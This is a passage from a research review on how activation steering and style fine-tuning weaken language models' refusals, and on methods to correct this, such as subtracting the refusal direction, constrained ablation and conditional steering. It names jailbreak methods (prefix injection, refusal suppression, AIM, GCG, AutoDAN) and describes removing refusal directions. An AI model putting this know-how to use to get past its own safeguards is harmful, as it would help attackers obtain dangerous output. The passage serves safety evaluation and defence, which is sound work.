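The audit by Li and colleagues suggests that the harm comes from the direction. They built nine steering vectors for each of six chat models (Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters). Besides the traits mentioned earlier, the vectors covered hallucination, corrigibility, a survival instinct and a preference for immediate reward. Depending on the trait, steering raised the unsafe-answer rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

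Random disturbance could lower the rate, perhaps by making a model worse at following a jailbreak's instructions. But we would not expect it to cause the reversal that Li and colleagues saw when they changed the sign of the multiplier. The steered models also remained generally competent. In almost every test, fewer than 5% of answers were incomprehensible, and knowledge scores mostly changed little.

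To find out whether overlap explained the differences between traits, Li and colleagues gave each vector a single safety score:

slope = [rate at +1.5 − rate at −1.5] / 3

For example, a vector that produces unsafe answers 40% of the time at a multiplier of +1.5 and 10% of the time at −1.5 has a slope of 10 percentage points per unit. For each model, they then fitted a straight line relating the nine slopes to the vectors' cosines with the refusal direction. The table shows the share of the variance in the slopes that the line explains. It would be 1 if all nine points lay on the line and 0 if the cosine didn't help predict the slope.

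| Model | No jailbreak | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the results under prefix injection, where the cosine explained at least 85% of the variance in five models but almost none in the smallest Qwen, Qwen2.5-3B. Steering changed that model's unsafe-answer rate under prefix injection by only 1.4 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for the 7B model, so there was hardly any variation to explain. The cosine predicted the 3B model's slopes reasonably well without a jailbreak and under refusal suppression, which suggests that the model isn't a real exception.

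The extra conditions also qualify the earlier finding that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. Without a jailbreak, a 0.1 decrease in cosine was associated with an increase of 2.0 to 2.9 points per unit of multiplier in the Qwen models, with no clear trend by size. Under refusal suppression, that increase grew from 3.2 points at 3 billion parameters to 24.2 at 32 billion. Testing a larger model only on direct requests would not reveal this extra sensitivity.

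### What nine vectors can show

Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 for Llama-2 and Gemma under prefix injection, but nine data points leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.70 to −0.99, so the share of variance explained could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

Even that interval assumes that the vectors are independent draws from a larger population, but Li and colleagues chose the traits from existing public datasets and built every vector from the same kind of multiple-choice question. The cosines also fall into two groups, one clearly positive and one clearly negative. A straight line through two clusters can explain most of the variance yet give little information about a vector with a cosine near zero. An edit for length or tone might well have such a cosine, and the nine traits include neither length nor hedging.

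The 18 regressions all use the same nine traits, so they are not separate confirmations. Their agreement shows that the pattern holds across models and prompts for these traits, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern holds for other traits.

The slope also misses harm that is equal in both directions. Suppose an unsteered model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time, and a vector raises the rate to 30% at both +1.5 and −1.5. Its slope is zero, just like a harmless vector's. The regression therefore measures only the sign-dependent part of the effect, which overlap should explain, and mostly excludes damage from the method alone. This probably mattered little in Li and colleagues' six models, where changing the sign roughly reversed the effects, but it could matter a lot in Llama-3.1-8B, where Li and Kasneci found damage in both directions.

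The regression also leaves out the vectors' lengths. Two vectors with the same cosine to the refusal direction but different lengths push a model by different amounts along that direction. The lengths may have been similar enough not to matter, but a developer comparing a short tone vector with a long format vector can't rely on the cosine alone.

A correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the damage. When Li and colleagues removed the overlap, the vectors kept most of their effect, so the cosine may partly be a marker of the damage rather than a cause.

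The findings of the audit and *The Rogue Scalpel* are compatible. A vector made by subtracting averages follows differences that occur in the model's own activations, so it can overlap strongly with the refusal direction, and a moderate push along it can affect refusal. A random vector has almost no overlap with that direction, but a push three quarters as long as the activation can disturb refusal in other ways.

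Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B with JailbreakBench. Without a jailbreak, Li and colleagues' vectors changed the model's unsafe-answer rate by an average of 2.9 points, up or down, including results at weak multipliers. Random vectors in the other study raised it by 3.8 points. The comparison is loose because the studies used different strengths and judges, but it suggests that small changes on direct requests, such as the two-point rise from the conciseness vector, are weak evidence that any particular vector is harmful.

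The method is a less convincing explanation under jailbreaks, at least for the trait vectors, because their effects are much larger and change sign with the multiplier. But *The Rogue Scalpel* tested random vectors only on direct requests, and Li and colleagues did not test them at all. Without a random vector of the same length for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the conciseness vector's 26-point rise under AutoDAN depended on its direction.

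### A style can weaken refusals without an edit

If style causes the harm, the harm should also appear in models whose activations haven't been edited. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect by changing the wording of harmful requests. Many requests in safety benchmarks combine a dangerous subject with a format instruction, such as "create a list of". The researchers had GPT-4o remove the format instruction from 2,134 requests and compared how 36 models responded to the two versions.

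The unsafe-answer rate was higher with the format instruction in 32 of the 36 models. Mistral models had the largest increases, while Llama and Gemma models had small increases or decreases. The increase did not correlate significantly with model size or release date.

Part of the effect may come from how the comparison was made. Removing "create a list of" reduces some requests to noun phrases with no instruction, and a model may respond to these with a definition or a question. However, Xiao and colleagues also added artificial style instructions in a controlled experiment, and the effect persisted.

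Models that put more attention on the style words than on the harmful subject tended to show larger increases, with a rank correlation of 0.46. In the public instruction data for the OLMo models, the researchers found that style phrases that accompanied unsafe answers appeared more often than those in unsuccessful requests. They suggest that a model may learn to associate a common format with harmless requests because its training data contains so many harmless examples in that format.

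This mechanism depends on the request, and an edit that turns every answer into a list doesn't add the words "create a list of" to the prompt. The edit may still produce activations similar to those the words would produce, especially if the developer built the vector from prompts with and without a format instruction, as Xiong and colleagues did for JSON. The vector would then contain whatever the model associates with such instructions, possibly including a representation of the request as harmless. In that case, the style and direction explanations would partly overlap.

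### Fine-tuning on a style

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, can also weaken refusals without any harmful data. Xiong and colleagues cite Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who found that training on ordinary instruction datasets could degrade safety. Even training meant to strengthen refusals can backfire. Xiong and colleagues cite Razin and co-authors (2025) on preference training, which widens the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer. Both answers can become less likely as the gap widens, and the lost probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning, such as compliance instead of refusal.

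Xiao and colleagues separated the effect of training from the effect of style. They took 1,000 harmless instructions, rewrote each as a request for a list or a poem, and made a version with the style wording removed. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on these sets, then tested every copy on harmful requests in each style.

Fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers regardless of the training and test styles, so the method causes part of the harm. The increase was much larger when the harmful requests matched the style of the training data, and mixing in examples without that style reduced it, so style also causes part of the harm. Training on lists did the most harm overall, including on requests in other styles, while training on a varied mixture of styles did the least.

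In a larger experiment, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless examples in each of six styles. The table shows the change in the unsafe-answer rate, in percentage points, on harmful requests written in the style of the training data.

| Training style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
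| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

Most of these rises are far larger than those from the style edits described earlier. These tests were also harsher in one respect, because the harmful requests asked for the style that the model had just learned to produce. Neither Xu and Sheng nor Li and Kasneci worded their harmful requests to match their edits.

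Training on Dolly and Alpaca, two general datasets with no single style, gave mixed results. Dolly raised the unsafe-answer rate by 30 to 42 points across the three models. Alpaca raised it by 18 points in Qwen and 5 in Llama, and left Gemma's almost unchanged. Developers who want to avoid activation editing therefore can't assume that fine-tuning is safe.

A further experiment indicates that the style need not cause harm if the model is also trained on refusals of requests for that style of writing. Xiao and colleagues added 50 safety examples, rewritten to match the training style, to the 10,000 harmless ones. For legal documents, Qwen's unsafe-answer rate then fell by 6.4 points, whereas it had risen by 70.5 without the safety examples. The model still learned the style about as well, judging by how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to a reference. When the safety examples were in assorted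 styles, the unsafe-answer rate rose by 44.5 points.

The first few words of an answer seem to matter here too. Xiao and colleagues tried a training method by Qi, Panda and colleagues that limits changes to the model's predictions for those words. With it, Llama's unsafe-answer rate rose by no more than 0.6 points in any of the six styles. The method failed in one case, Gemma with Shakespearean English, where the rate rose by 26.7 points. The models also often learned the style less well with this method, which may explain some of the protection.

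Xiong and colleagues attribute the harm from their JSON vector to the same early words. If they are right, adding a single vector to a model's activations can damage refusals in the same way as fine-tuning its weights on thousands of examples.

### Methods need a comparison at equal strength

None of these studies compared refusals across prompting, fine-tuning and activation editing while keeping the style and its degree the same. Their measures of style are also not interchangeable. Xu and Sheng counted answers that showed the intended style, Li and Kasneci measured length, Xiong and colleagues counted valid JSON, and Xiao and colleagues used a preference score that also rewards quality.

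Without a common measure, a comparison can mislead in either direction. Suppose a system prompt halves the length of a model's answers and raises its unsafe-answer rate by 3 percentage points, while an activation edit shortens the answers by only a tenth and raises the rate by 2 points. The edit looks safer, but it might raise the rate by 12 points at the strength needed to halve the answers.

With the strengths matched, the developer could start to divide up those 12 points. The prompt's 3 points would estimate the contribution of the style. If random vectors of the same length as the edit raised the rate by 5 points, that would estimate the contribution of the method, leaving 4 for the direction:

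12 − 3 − 5 = 4

This assumes the effects are additive, but they may not be. If the model refuses above a threshold, two changes that are each too small to stop a refusal can stop it together. The 4 points might then come from the combination of brevity and disturbance, and a cleaner vector would not remove them.

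## Can the safety cost be taken out of a style edit?

Li and Kasneci corrected the conciseness vector that had made Qwen2.5-7B easier to jailbreak. The corrected vector shortened answers just as much, and the model's average unsafe-answer rate fell below that of the unedited model. No other published study has both corrected a style vector and measured refusals. The correction had to be learned, because simply subtracting the refusal direction from the vector removes only part of the harm.

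### Subtracting the refusal direction

If a steering vector v weakens refusals because it overlaps with the refusal direction, a developer can take the overlap out before using it. With r as the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the repaired vector is

v − (v·r)r

This repair applies directional ablation to the steering vector instead of the model's activations, so the model keeps whatever refusal signal it computes itself. In the earlier invented example, the "concise" vector had a length of 10 and a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal direction r. The repair changes its component along r from −2 to 0 but shortens it only to 9.8, so the steering is nearly as strong as before.

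Li and colleagues repaired all nine trait vectors this way in each of six models. They then averaged the size of the change in the unsafe-answer rate, up or down, over all traits and multipliers. The table gives that average in percentage points under prefix injection, and the mean reduction over their three test conditions.

| Model | Original vectors | Repaired vectors | Mean reduction, all conditions |
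|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.8 | 2.1 | 25% |
| Gemma-7B | 5.6 | 4.7 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.5 | 11.2 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.6 | 17.4 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.7 | 10.2 | 19% |

In the models with more than 3 billion parameters, the repair typically cut the disturbance by 15% to 25%. The measure counts changes in both directions, so some of that reduction is a loss of safety. For example, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made models refuse more, and the repair weakened that effect too.

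Removing one known refusal direction does not eliminate the whole safety cost. Li and colleagues offer the two explanations given earlier for what remains: the vectors may overlap with other refusal directions, or later layers may regenerate the missing component.

### Learning what to remove

Li and Kasneci's method, constrained ablation, replaces the refusal direction with a direction b that training finds. It removes b from the steering vector and then restores the vector's original length:

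w = v − (v·b)b

v* = w × |v| / |w|

Because v* is as long as v, it cannot look safer merely by changing the activations less. Training starts from a random b and adjusts it using three measurements of the steered model's predictions.

*Safety.* The researchers collected 1,844 harmful requests and either left them plain or wrapped them in prefix injection, refusal suppression or AIM. For each one, they recorded the first four tokens of the unedited model's response. At each of those tokens, they compared the probabilities that the unedited model (p) and the steered model (q) gave to the tokens on their refusal list, such as "cannot":

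D = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)], summed over the refusal tokens s

Suppose the list contains one token, and the unedited model gives it a probability of 0.9. If steering halves that to 0.45, D is 0.62. If steering raises it to 0.95, D is −0.05. Training minimises the average of D, so it pushes the steered model to refuse as readily as the unedited one, and then even more readily.

*Steering effect.* For each behaviour, the researchers recorded 16 tokens from the model with its original vector on each of 800 to 900 prompts. They then measured how far the corrected vector's predictions diverged from the original's, this time over the whole vocabulary. The divergence must stay below a tolerance ε, which they set at 0.003 for the Qwen models and 0.005 for Llama.

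*False refusals.* This test measured whether the corrected vector made refusal tokens more likely than in the unedited model, using 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. No increase was allowed.

A fixed penalty for breaking each limit would need tuning by hand for every vector. Constrained ablation adjusts the penalties as it goes. At each step, it moves b slightly to reduce

L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε) + λ₂L_false

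and then updates the weights, for example

λ₁ ← max(0, λ₁ + η(L_effect − ε))

where η sets the size of the update. If the corrected vector has lost too much of the steering effect, λ₁ grows and the next steps give the effect more importance. If there is room to spare, λ₁ shrinks and training concentrates on safety. For Qwen2.5-7B, λ₁ started at 0.4 and η was 0.25, so a measured divergence of 0.043 would raise λ₁ to 0.41. Mathematicians call this a primal-dual method, b being the primal variable and the weights the dual ones.

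The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best direction or meet the limits exactly, though Li and Kasneci report that the weights usually settled. Correcting one vector for a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model took about 90 minutes on a single data-centre GPU. They trained at multipliers up to ±0.5 and tested up to ±1.5.

### Results on the main vectors

The table shows unsafe-answer rates for the power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility vectors at a multiplier of 1, averaged over direct requests and six jailbreaks.

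| Model | Unedited | Steered | Refusal direction subtracted | Constrained ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Subtracting the refusal direction removed almost half of the rise in Qwen2.5-14B but less than a sixth of it in the other two models. It did not improve Llama's worst case. The highest rate for any single vector and condition was 51.2% with the original vectors, 51.4% after subtraction and 8.3% after constrained ablation.

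By GPT-4o's ratings, the corrected vectors still had 88% of the original steering effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 105% in Qwen2.5-7B and 113% in Llama. Li and Kasneci suggest that the effect grew in the latter two because the harmful part of each vector had counteracted the intended behaviour. It may also have grown because restoring the vector's length enlarges everything left after the removal, including the useful part.

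False refusals hardly changed on everyday instructions. On XSTest's harmless prompts that sound alarming, they rose by at most 3.2 points over the unedited model, in Llama with a subtracted vector. With both the original and the corrected vector, that model refused to explain the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company".

### Results on conciseness and flattery

The corrected conciseness vector reduced length by 10.91 and the original reduced it by 10.69, in the same unstated unit. The table compares the unedited Qwen2.5-7B with the model steered by the corrected vector.

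| Condition | Unedited | Corrected conciseness vector |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Prefix injection | 15.0% | about 15% |
| Refusal suppression | 28.8% | 16.2% |
| AIM | 32.3% | 2.1% |
| GCG | 37.9% | 15.0% |
| PAIR | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| AutoDAN | 44.4% | 22.1% |
| Mean | 24.5% | 12.2% |

The average fell by 12.3 points, and four of the jailbreaks accounted for the entire drop. (The figure for prefix injection is inferred from the mean.) Results on direct requests were about the same as before. False refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0% on everyday instructions and from 1.2% to 2.0% on XSTest.

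This result is encouraging for a developer who wants short answers, but it comes from one vector in one model at one multiplier. Li and Kasneci tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following only on the three main vectors, so their tests don't show whether the shorter answers were as accurate.

They also corrected a sycophancy vector. Adding the original vector raised the unsafe-answer rate 10.6 points above the unedited model's, while adding the corrected one lowered it to 5.5 points below. The corrected vector also made the answers slightly more sycophantic than the original vector did. A developer who wanted less flattery would subtract the corrected vector, but they did not test that.

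Each vector needs its own correction. The directions that training found for the three main vectors were only moderately similar, with cosines from 0.24 to 0.84. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of those three directions from the sycophancy vector, the unsafe-answer rate still rose by 4.7 points.

### Is the harm a separate part of the vector?

Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety can be separated from the steering effect. Their best evidence comes from varying the tolerance for the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-14B. The original vector raised the unsafe-answer rate by 9.9 points and the power-seeking rating by 1.64. With the tightest tolerance, the unsafe-answer rate ended 2.7 points below the unedited model's while the rating still rose by 1.52, so all the measured harm was gone and only 7% of the steering effect was lost. With the loosest tolerance, the rate ended 4.0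 points below the unedited model's, but the rating rose by only 0.65. The further 1.3-point drop in unsafe answers therefore came with the loss of more than half of the original steering effect.

However, the separation depends on the two limits. The next table shows results for the corrigibility vector in Llama-3.1-8B with one or both limits removed, given as changes from the unedited model. The rates are in percentage points, and the steering effect is on a ten-point scale.

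| Limits applied | Unsafe answers | Steering effect | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| Steering effect only | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| False refusals only | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Unconstrained training restored refusals of harmful requests by making the model refuse about half of the harmless ones too. Li and Kasneci therefore describe the harmful component as separable but "tightly entangled" with the steering effect and with appropriate refusals. The result shows that a good compromise exists for these vectors, but not that each vector is a combination of distinct style and harm parts.

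Constrained ablation can also add a refusal component to a vector that had none, which is another reason for caution. In an invented example, the vector (0, 10) has a refusal component of 0 and a style component of 10. Removing its component along the direction (−0.96, 0.28) leaves (2.69, 9.22), and restoring the original length gives (2.8, 9.6). The vector keeps 96% of its style component but now has a refusal component of 2.8. In general, the method can turn a vector into any vector of the same length that lies less than 90 degrees from it.

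Training at both positive and negative multipliers should discourage corrected vectors from overlapping with a refusal direction, since a component that strengthens refusal when added should weaken it when subtracted. Yet Qwen2.5-7B's corrected vectors made jailbreaks less successful with either sign. AutoDAN's success rate fell by about 19 points when the researchers added the vectors and by more than 30 when they subtracted them. Such overlap alone can't explain both drops, so the vectors may be interfering with the jailbreaks in some other way.

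Removing one direction worked as well as removing several, but this result also doesn't show how many dimensions the harm occupies. Li and Kasneci removed two, four and eight dimensions from the conciseness vector and found no benefit over removing one, which they take as a sign that a low-rank correction captures the harm. But the part of a vector removed along several dimensions is itself a single vector, and removing that vector's direction alone gives exactly the same result. All four versions could therefore have reached the same corrected vectors, and the differences between them reflect how well the training went.

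### Less harm or more refusal?

The safety measurement rewards the steered model for refusing more than the unedited one, and it fell below zero during training. The drop in jailbreak success from 24.5% to 12.2% with the conciseness vector is therefore a change in the model's refusals. A developer may welcome this change, and it meets the requirement that jailbreaks succeed no more often than before, at least on average. It is weaker evidence that the safety cost can be separated from the style edit. The vector could still contain the original harm, masked by added resistance to certain jailbreaks, and that resistance might not extend to a jailbreak that works differently.

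The Qwen2.5-14B results give some support to this worry. With the corrected main vectors, the model's average unsafe-answer rate was lower than the unedited model's only because the rate fell by 13.9 points against AIM, one of the jailbreaks used in training. Over the other six conditions, the rate was about 0.7 points higher than without steering.

Four of the seven test conditions also appeared in training, though with different harmful requests. The table separates them from the three that did not, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. It gives the average change in percentage points from the unedited model at a multiplier of 1, calculated from the results for the individual vectors.

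| Model | Familiar conditions: original | Corrected | New jailbreaks: original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.5 | −7.9 | +9.1 | −10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +15.8 | −3.9 | +20.5 | +1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +10.5 | +0.4 | +11.6 | +1.1 |

The correction clearly also works on the new jailbreaks. Even in the two models where steering still made these jailbreaks slightly more successful, the correction removed about nine tenths of the increase. The earlier doubt about stale prompts also applies to these results.

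Li and Kasneci report that the corrected vectors, averaged over all three, raised the rate by no more than 5 points for any combination of model, multiplier and jailbreak. The largest average rise was 4.6 points, for Llama under prefix injection at a multiplier of 1.5, but most of it came from the corrigibility vector, which raised the rate by 12.5 points, compared with 0.8 for power-seeking and 0.4 for self-awareness. The corrected corrigibility vector also raised the rate by 10.8 points under refusal suppression and by 7.1 with no jailbreak. The original vector was still far worse, raising the rate by 47.2 points under prefix injection. But the correction was trained at a multiplier of 0.5 and evidently worked less well at 1.5, so a developer who increases the strength of a corrected edit would have to test it again.

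This evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2024. Under jailbreaks, harm rose more steeply with overlap in larger Qwen models, so a correction that leaves a little harm in a 7B model may leave more in a larger one.

### Switching the edit off for harmful requests

A developer could instead keep the style vector as it is and avoid applying it where it does harm. Conditional steering, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced, adds a vector only when the prompt's activations meet a condition:

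h + f(h)αv

Here f(h) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The condition vector for detecting harmful requests comes from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. At an early layer, the method measures how closely the activation aligns with that vector and compares the result with a threshold. A search over layers and thresholds finds the setting that best separates the two kinds of prompt.

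Lee and colleagues used this to make models refuse more. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model with little safety training, the refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful requests and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. They write that the same condition could control when most other kinds of steering are applied, and they show that reversing the comparison applies the vector to exactly the prompts it previously skipped. A developer could therefore add a "concise" vector only to requests that don't look harmful, though the experiments steered refusal, not style.

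The condition can misclassify prompts. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared conditional steering with their own method, and all three models scored 0% on two mathematics benchmarks under conditional steering. They think the condition treated the problems as malicious prompts and triggered refusals. The original experiments used everyday instructions as harmless prompts, so mathematics may have been unfamiliar. Conditional steering may also have been poorly tuned, since researchers do not always tune competing methods carefully.

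That mistake would matter much less for a style edit. If the condition misclassified a maths problem as harmful, the model would answer it at its usual length. The more serious mistake is to classify a disguised harmful request as harmless and apply the edit. Suppose an edit raises the unsafe-answer rate under a jailbreak by 12 points, and the condition recognises 70% of the jailbroken requests. If the other 30% are typical, the rise shrinks to 3.6 points. They probably aren't typical, because the requests it misses are likely to be those the model was already closest to answering. Since false alarms do little harm, the developer could set the threshold to treat anything doubtful as harmful.

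### Making the edit vanish by construction

Sheng and colleagues avoid an on-off switch. Their method computes a different push for each activation by multiplying it by a matrix Δ:

h + λΔh

They choose Δ so that the push is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for malicious ones. To keep the push near zero for harmless prompts, they use the null space of the harmless activations, the directions along which those activations have no component. For example, if each activation had three numbers and the harmless ones were (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0), a projection P that keeps only the third number would turn both into zero. A malicious activation of (2, 1, 4) would become (0, 0, 4), and a second matrix, fitted by regression, would map that remainder onto the refusal direction.

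Real activations have some component along almost every direction, so the method treats the directions with the least activity as empty. Harmless prompts therefore receive a small push instead of none. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the share of jailbreaks the model resisted from 48% to 92%, while compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 92.4% to 91.2%. Adding the refusal direction to every prompt stopped all the jailbreaks but cut that compliance to 4%.

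They also built their method to strengthen refusal, and their paper reports no style edits. A version for style would swap the roles, keeping Δh close to zero for harmful requests and close to the style vector for harmless ones. It would protect refusals only for harmful requests that resemble the sample used to find the null space. Goyal and Daumé's projection suggested that jailbroken requests may lie close to harmless ones, so the sample would have to include jailbreaks.

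### Editing a few components, or training the model first

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, spread an edit unevenly over the weights. They treat each attention head and each neuron as a separate component with its own weight matrix W, and add to it

λ s kᵀ

where s is the steering direction and k is the direction of Wᵀs, both scaled to length 1. Xu and Sheng's weight edit has the same form. What Sun and colleagues add is a separate strength λ for each component. They compute the cosine g between s and the component's average output, and then set

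λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − a, 0) / c

with constants a and c that limit the number and size of the edits. If a is 0.1 and c is 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 1, one with g = −0.3 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.05 stays as it was.

This method could spare refusals if the components that produce them contribute little to the style. Where a component contributes to both, the edit still changes activations along s, and therefore along the refusal direction to the extent that the two overlap. Unlike conditional steering and the null-space method, this one was designed for more than refusal. With performance on other tasks held equal, Sun and colleagues report advantages over the best steering method of 12.2% in shortening a model's reasoning, 17.2% in safety and 9.8% in truthfulness. These gains are on different objectives, so the result on length is not evidence that refusals survived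 the shortening.

*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes training the model before steering it, so that its predictions on harmless prompts stay nearly the same with or without a steering vector. Its main aim, too, was to strengthen resistance to jailbreaks without spoiling ordinary answers. To protect refusals from a style vector, a developer would train for unchanged predictions on harmful requests, including jailbroken ones, and let the style change everywhere else. That requires fine-tuning the model, which activation editing is meant to avoid and which could itself weaken refusals.

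## Which tests would show that refusals survive?

Li and Kasneci have come closest to a full safety test of a style edit, with six jailbreaks and two sets of harmless prompts. However, they tested the conciseness vector at only one strength and did not compare it with random vectors or with a model prompted to be brief. A developer who wants to show that refusals survive would have to add these tests and also cover long conversations and tool use. The developer should decide beforehand how many extra unsafe answers would count as failure, because a limit chosen after seeing the results may be too generous.

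### Choosing the strength

The developer needs to define a useful change in style, such as answers 40% shorter with no loss of accuracy, and then try several multipliers on harmless prompts to find the smallest that achieves it. The main safety result is the unsafe-answer rate at that multiplier. Xu and Sheng set the strength of their edits similarly, trying values from 0.5 to 1.9 on harmless prompts and balancing style against answer quality. Because they did this without looking at safety results, they could not favour a value that happened to look safe.

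The safety tests should still cover the other multipliers. Tests at higher multipliers show how much safety declines if someone later strengthens the edit, and tests at negative multipliers help distinguish an edit that overlaps with refusal from one that disturbs the model generally. Plotting the unsafe-answer rate against the change in length, instead of against the multiplier, makes different vectors and models comparable.

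### Controls

The edited model needs more than one comparison.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Unedited model, run twice | How much answers vary by chance |
| Model with its refusal direction removed | Whether the test can detect lost refusals |
| Random vectors of the same length | Harm from pushing the activations in any direction |
| Unedited model prompted to use the style | Harm from the style itself |

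For comparison, the tests should apply random vectors to the same layer and tokens as the style vector. One random vector is not enough, because it might be unusually mild or harmful. With 19, a style vector that was no different from a random one would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most harm of all 20. The random vectors should also be tested on jailbreaks, since *The Rogue Scalpel* tested them only on direct requests.

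For the prompted control, the developer rewords an instruction until the unedited model's answers are as short as the edited model's. The instruction should mention only brevity, because a ban on apologies could itself change refusals. Matching the style this way looks feasible. In Xu and Sheng's tests on Llama-3-8B, 99% of answers showed the intended style with a system prompt and 95% with the weight edit. The prompted answers also scored slightly higher for quality (7.62 against 7.13 out of 10). But Xu and Sheng left the prompted model out of their safety comparison.

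### What the benchmarks measure

JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests on subjects such as harassment, disinformation and privacy violations, and 100 harmless requests on similar subjects. It also includes 300 answers that people have labelled as harmful or not, which developers can use to check automated judges.

StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024, supplies both harmful questions and a way to score the answers. It was a response to "empty" jailbreaks, which get a model to comply but yield nothing useful. A judge decides whether the model refused and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The score runs from 0 to 1:

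score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

XSTest and OR-Bench measure needless refusals. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and, for contrast, 200 harmful ones. OR-Bench is a much larger collection of harmless prompts that look toxic, and its hard subset consists of those that leading models tended to refuse.

OR-Bench's hard subset is more sensitive than XSTest for some models. Li and Kasneci found that unedited Qwen2.5-7B refused only 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. On the hard subset, Goyal and Daumé found that the same model answered 52% of prompts and Llama-3.1-8B answered 43%, so an edit could raise or lower either rate. One of their edits raised Llama's rate to 100%.

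All four benchmarks were public by 2025, and steering papers published in 2026 still rely on them. Newer models may have seen the prompts in training and learned to refuse those specific requests. An edit might preserve these memorised refusals while weakening refusals of unfamiliar requests, which the benchmarks would miss. A developer could guard against this by testing on newly written requests that it keeps private.

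### Harmful and harmless requests together

An edit can lower the refusal rate on harmful requests by making the model more willing to answer everything, or by making it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. If H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses and F is the share of borderline harmless ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

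where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The table shows two invented edits that reduce refusals of harmful requests equally.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95% | 10% | 2.93 |
| Edit A | 85% | 3% | 2.92 |
| Edit B | 85% | 10% | 2.32 |

Edit A makes the model more likely to answer in general but leaves discrimination almost unchanged, while Edit B damages discrimination. Both fail the safety test. A small push back towards refusal might repair A, but would cause more needless refusals with B. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts about safety priorities can move a model's threshold in the same way as A. A prompt that asks only for brevity might have a similar side effect, so the prompted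 control should also be tested on both kinds of request.

### Attacks aimed at the edited model

Jailbreaks with fixed wording are easy to run and repeat, but a real attacker can adapt the wording to the edited model. For automated attacks such as GCG, the developer should run a new search against both the original and the edited model, with the same number of steps and several random starting points. Trying every resulting prompt on both models then shows whether the edited model also resists new attacks or only the prompts found against the original.

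In the example table below, the first row uses Li and Kasneci's results for GCG and the conciseness vector, assuming they searched for the prompts on the unedited model. The second row is invented.

| Model used for the search | Success on unedited model | Success on edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 38% | 17% |
| Edited | 20% | 45% |

The fair comparison is 38% with 45%, a rise of 7 points, because an attacker would search against the model in use. From the first row alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that the edit made the model safer by 21 points.

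### Long conversations and tool use

The safety tests of style edits described so far used single requests. In a long conversation, an edited model's earlier answers become part of its input, so the edit can affect a refusal both through the activations and through that earlier text. Xu and Sheng ran long dialogues, but only to test whether the style lasted.

A developer could make the same harmful request at the first, tenth and fortieth turns of a harmless conversation, and add some conversations that approach a harmful subject gradually. If the edited model refuses less often at turn 40, the developer can give the edited model's transcript to the unedited model. The earlier text is at least partly responsible if the unedited model also answers, while the activation edit matters more than the text if only the edited model does.

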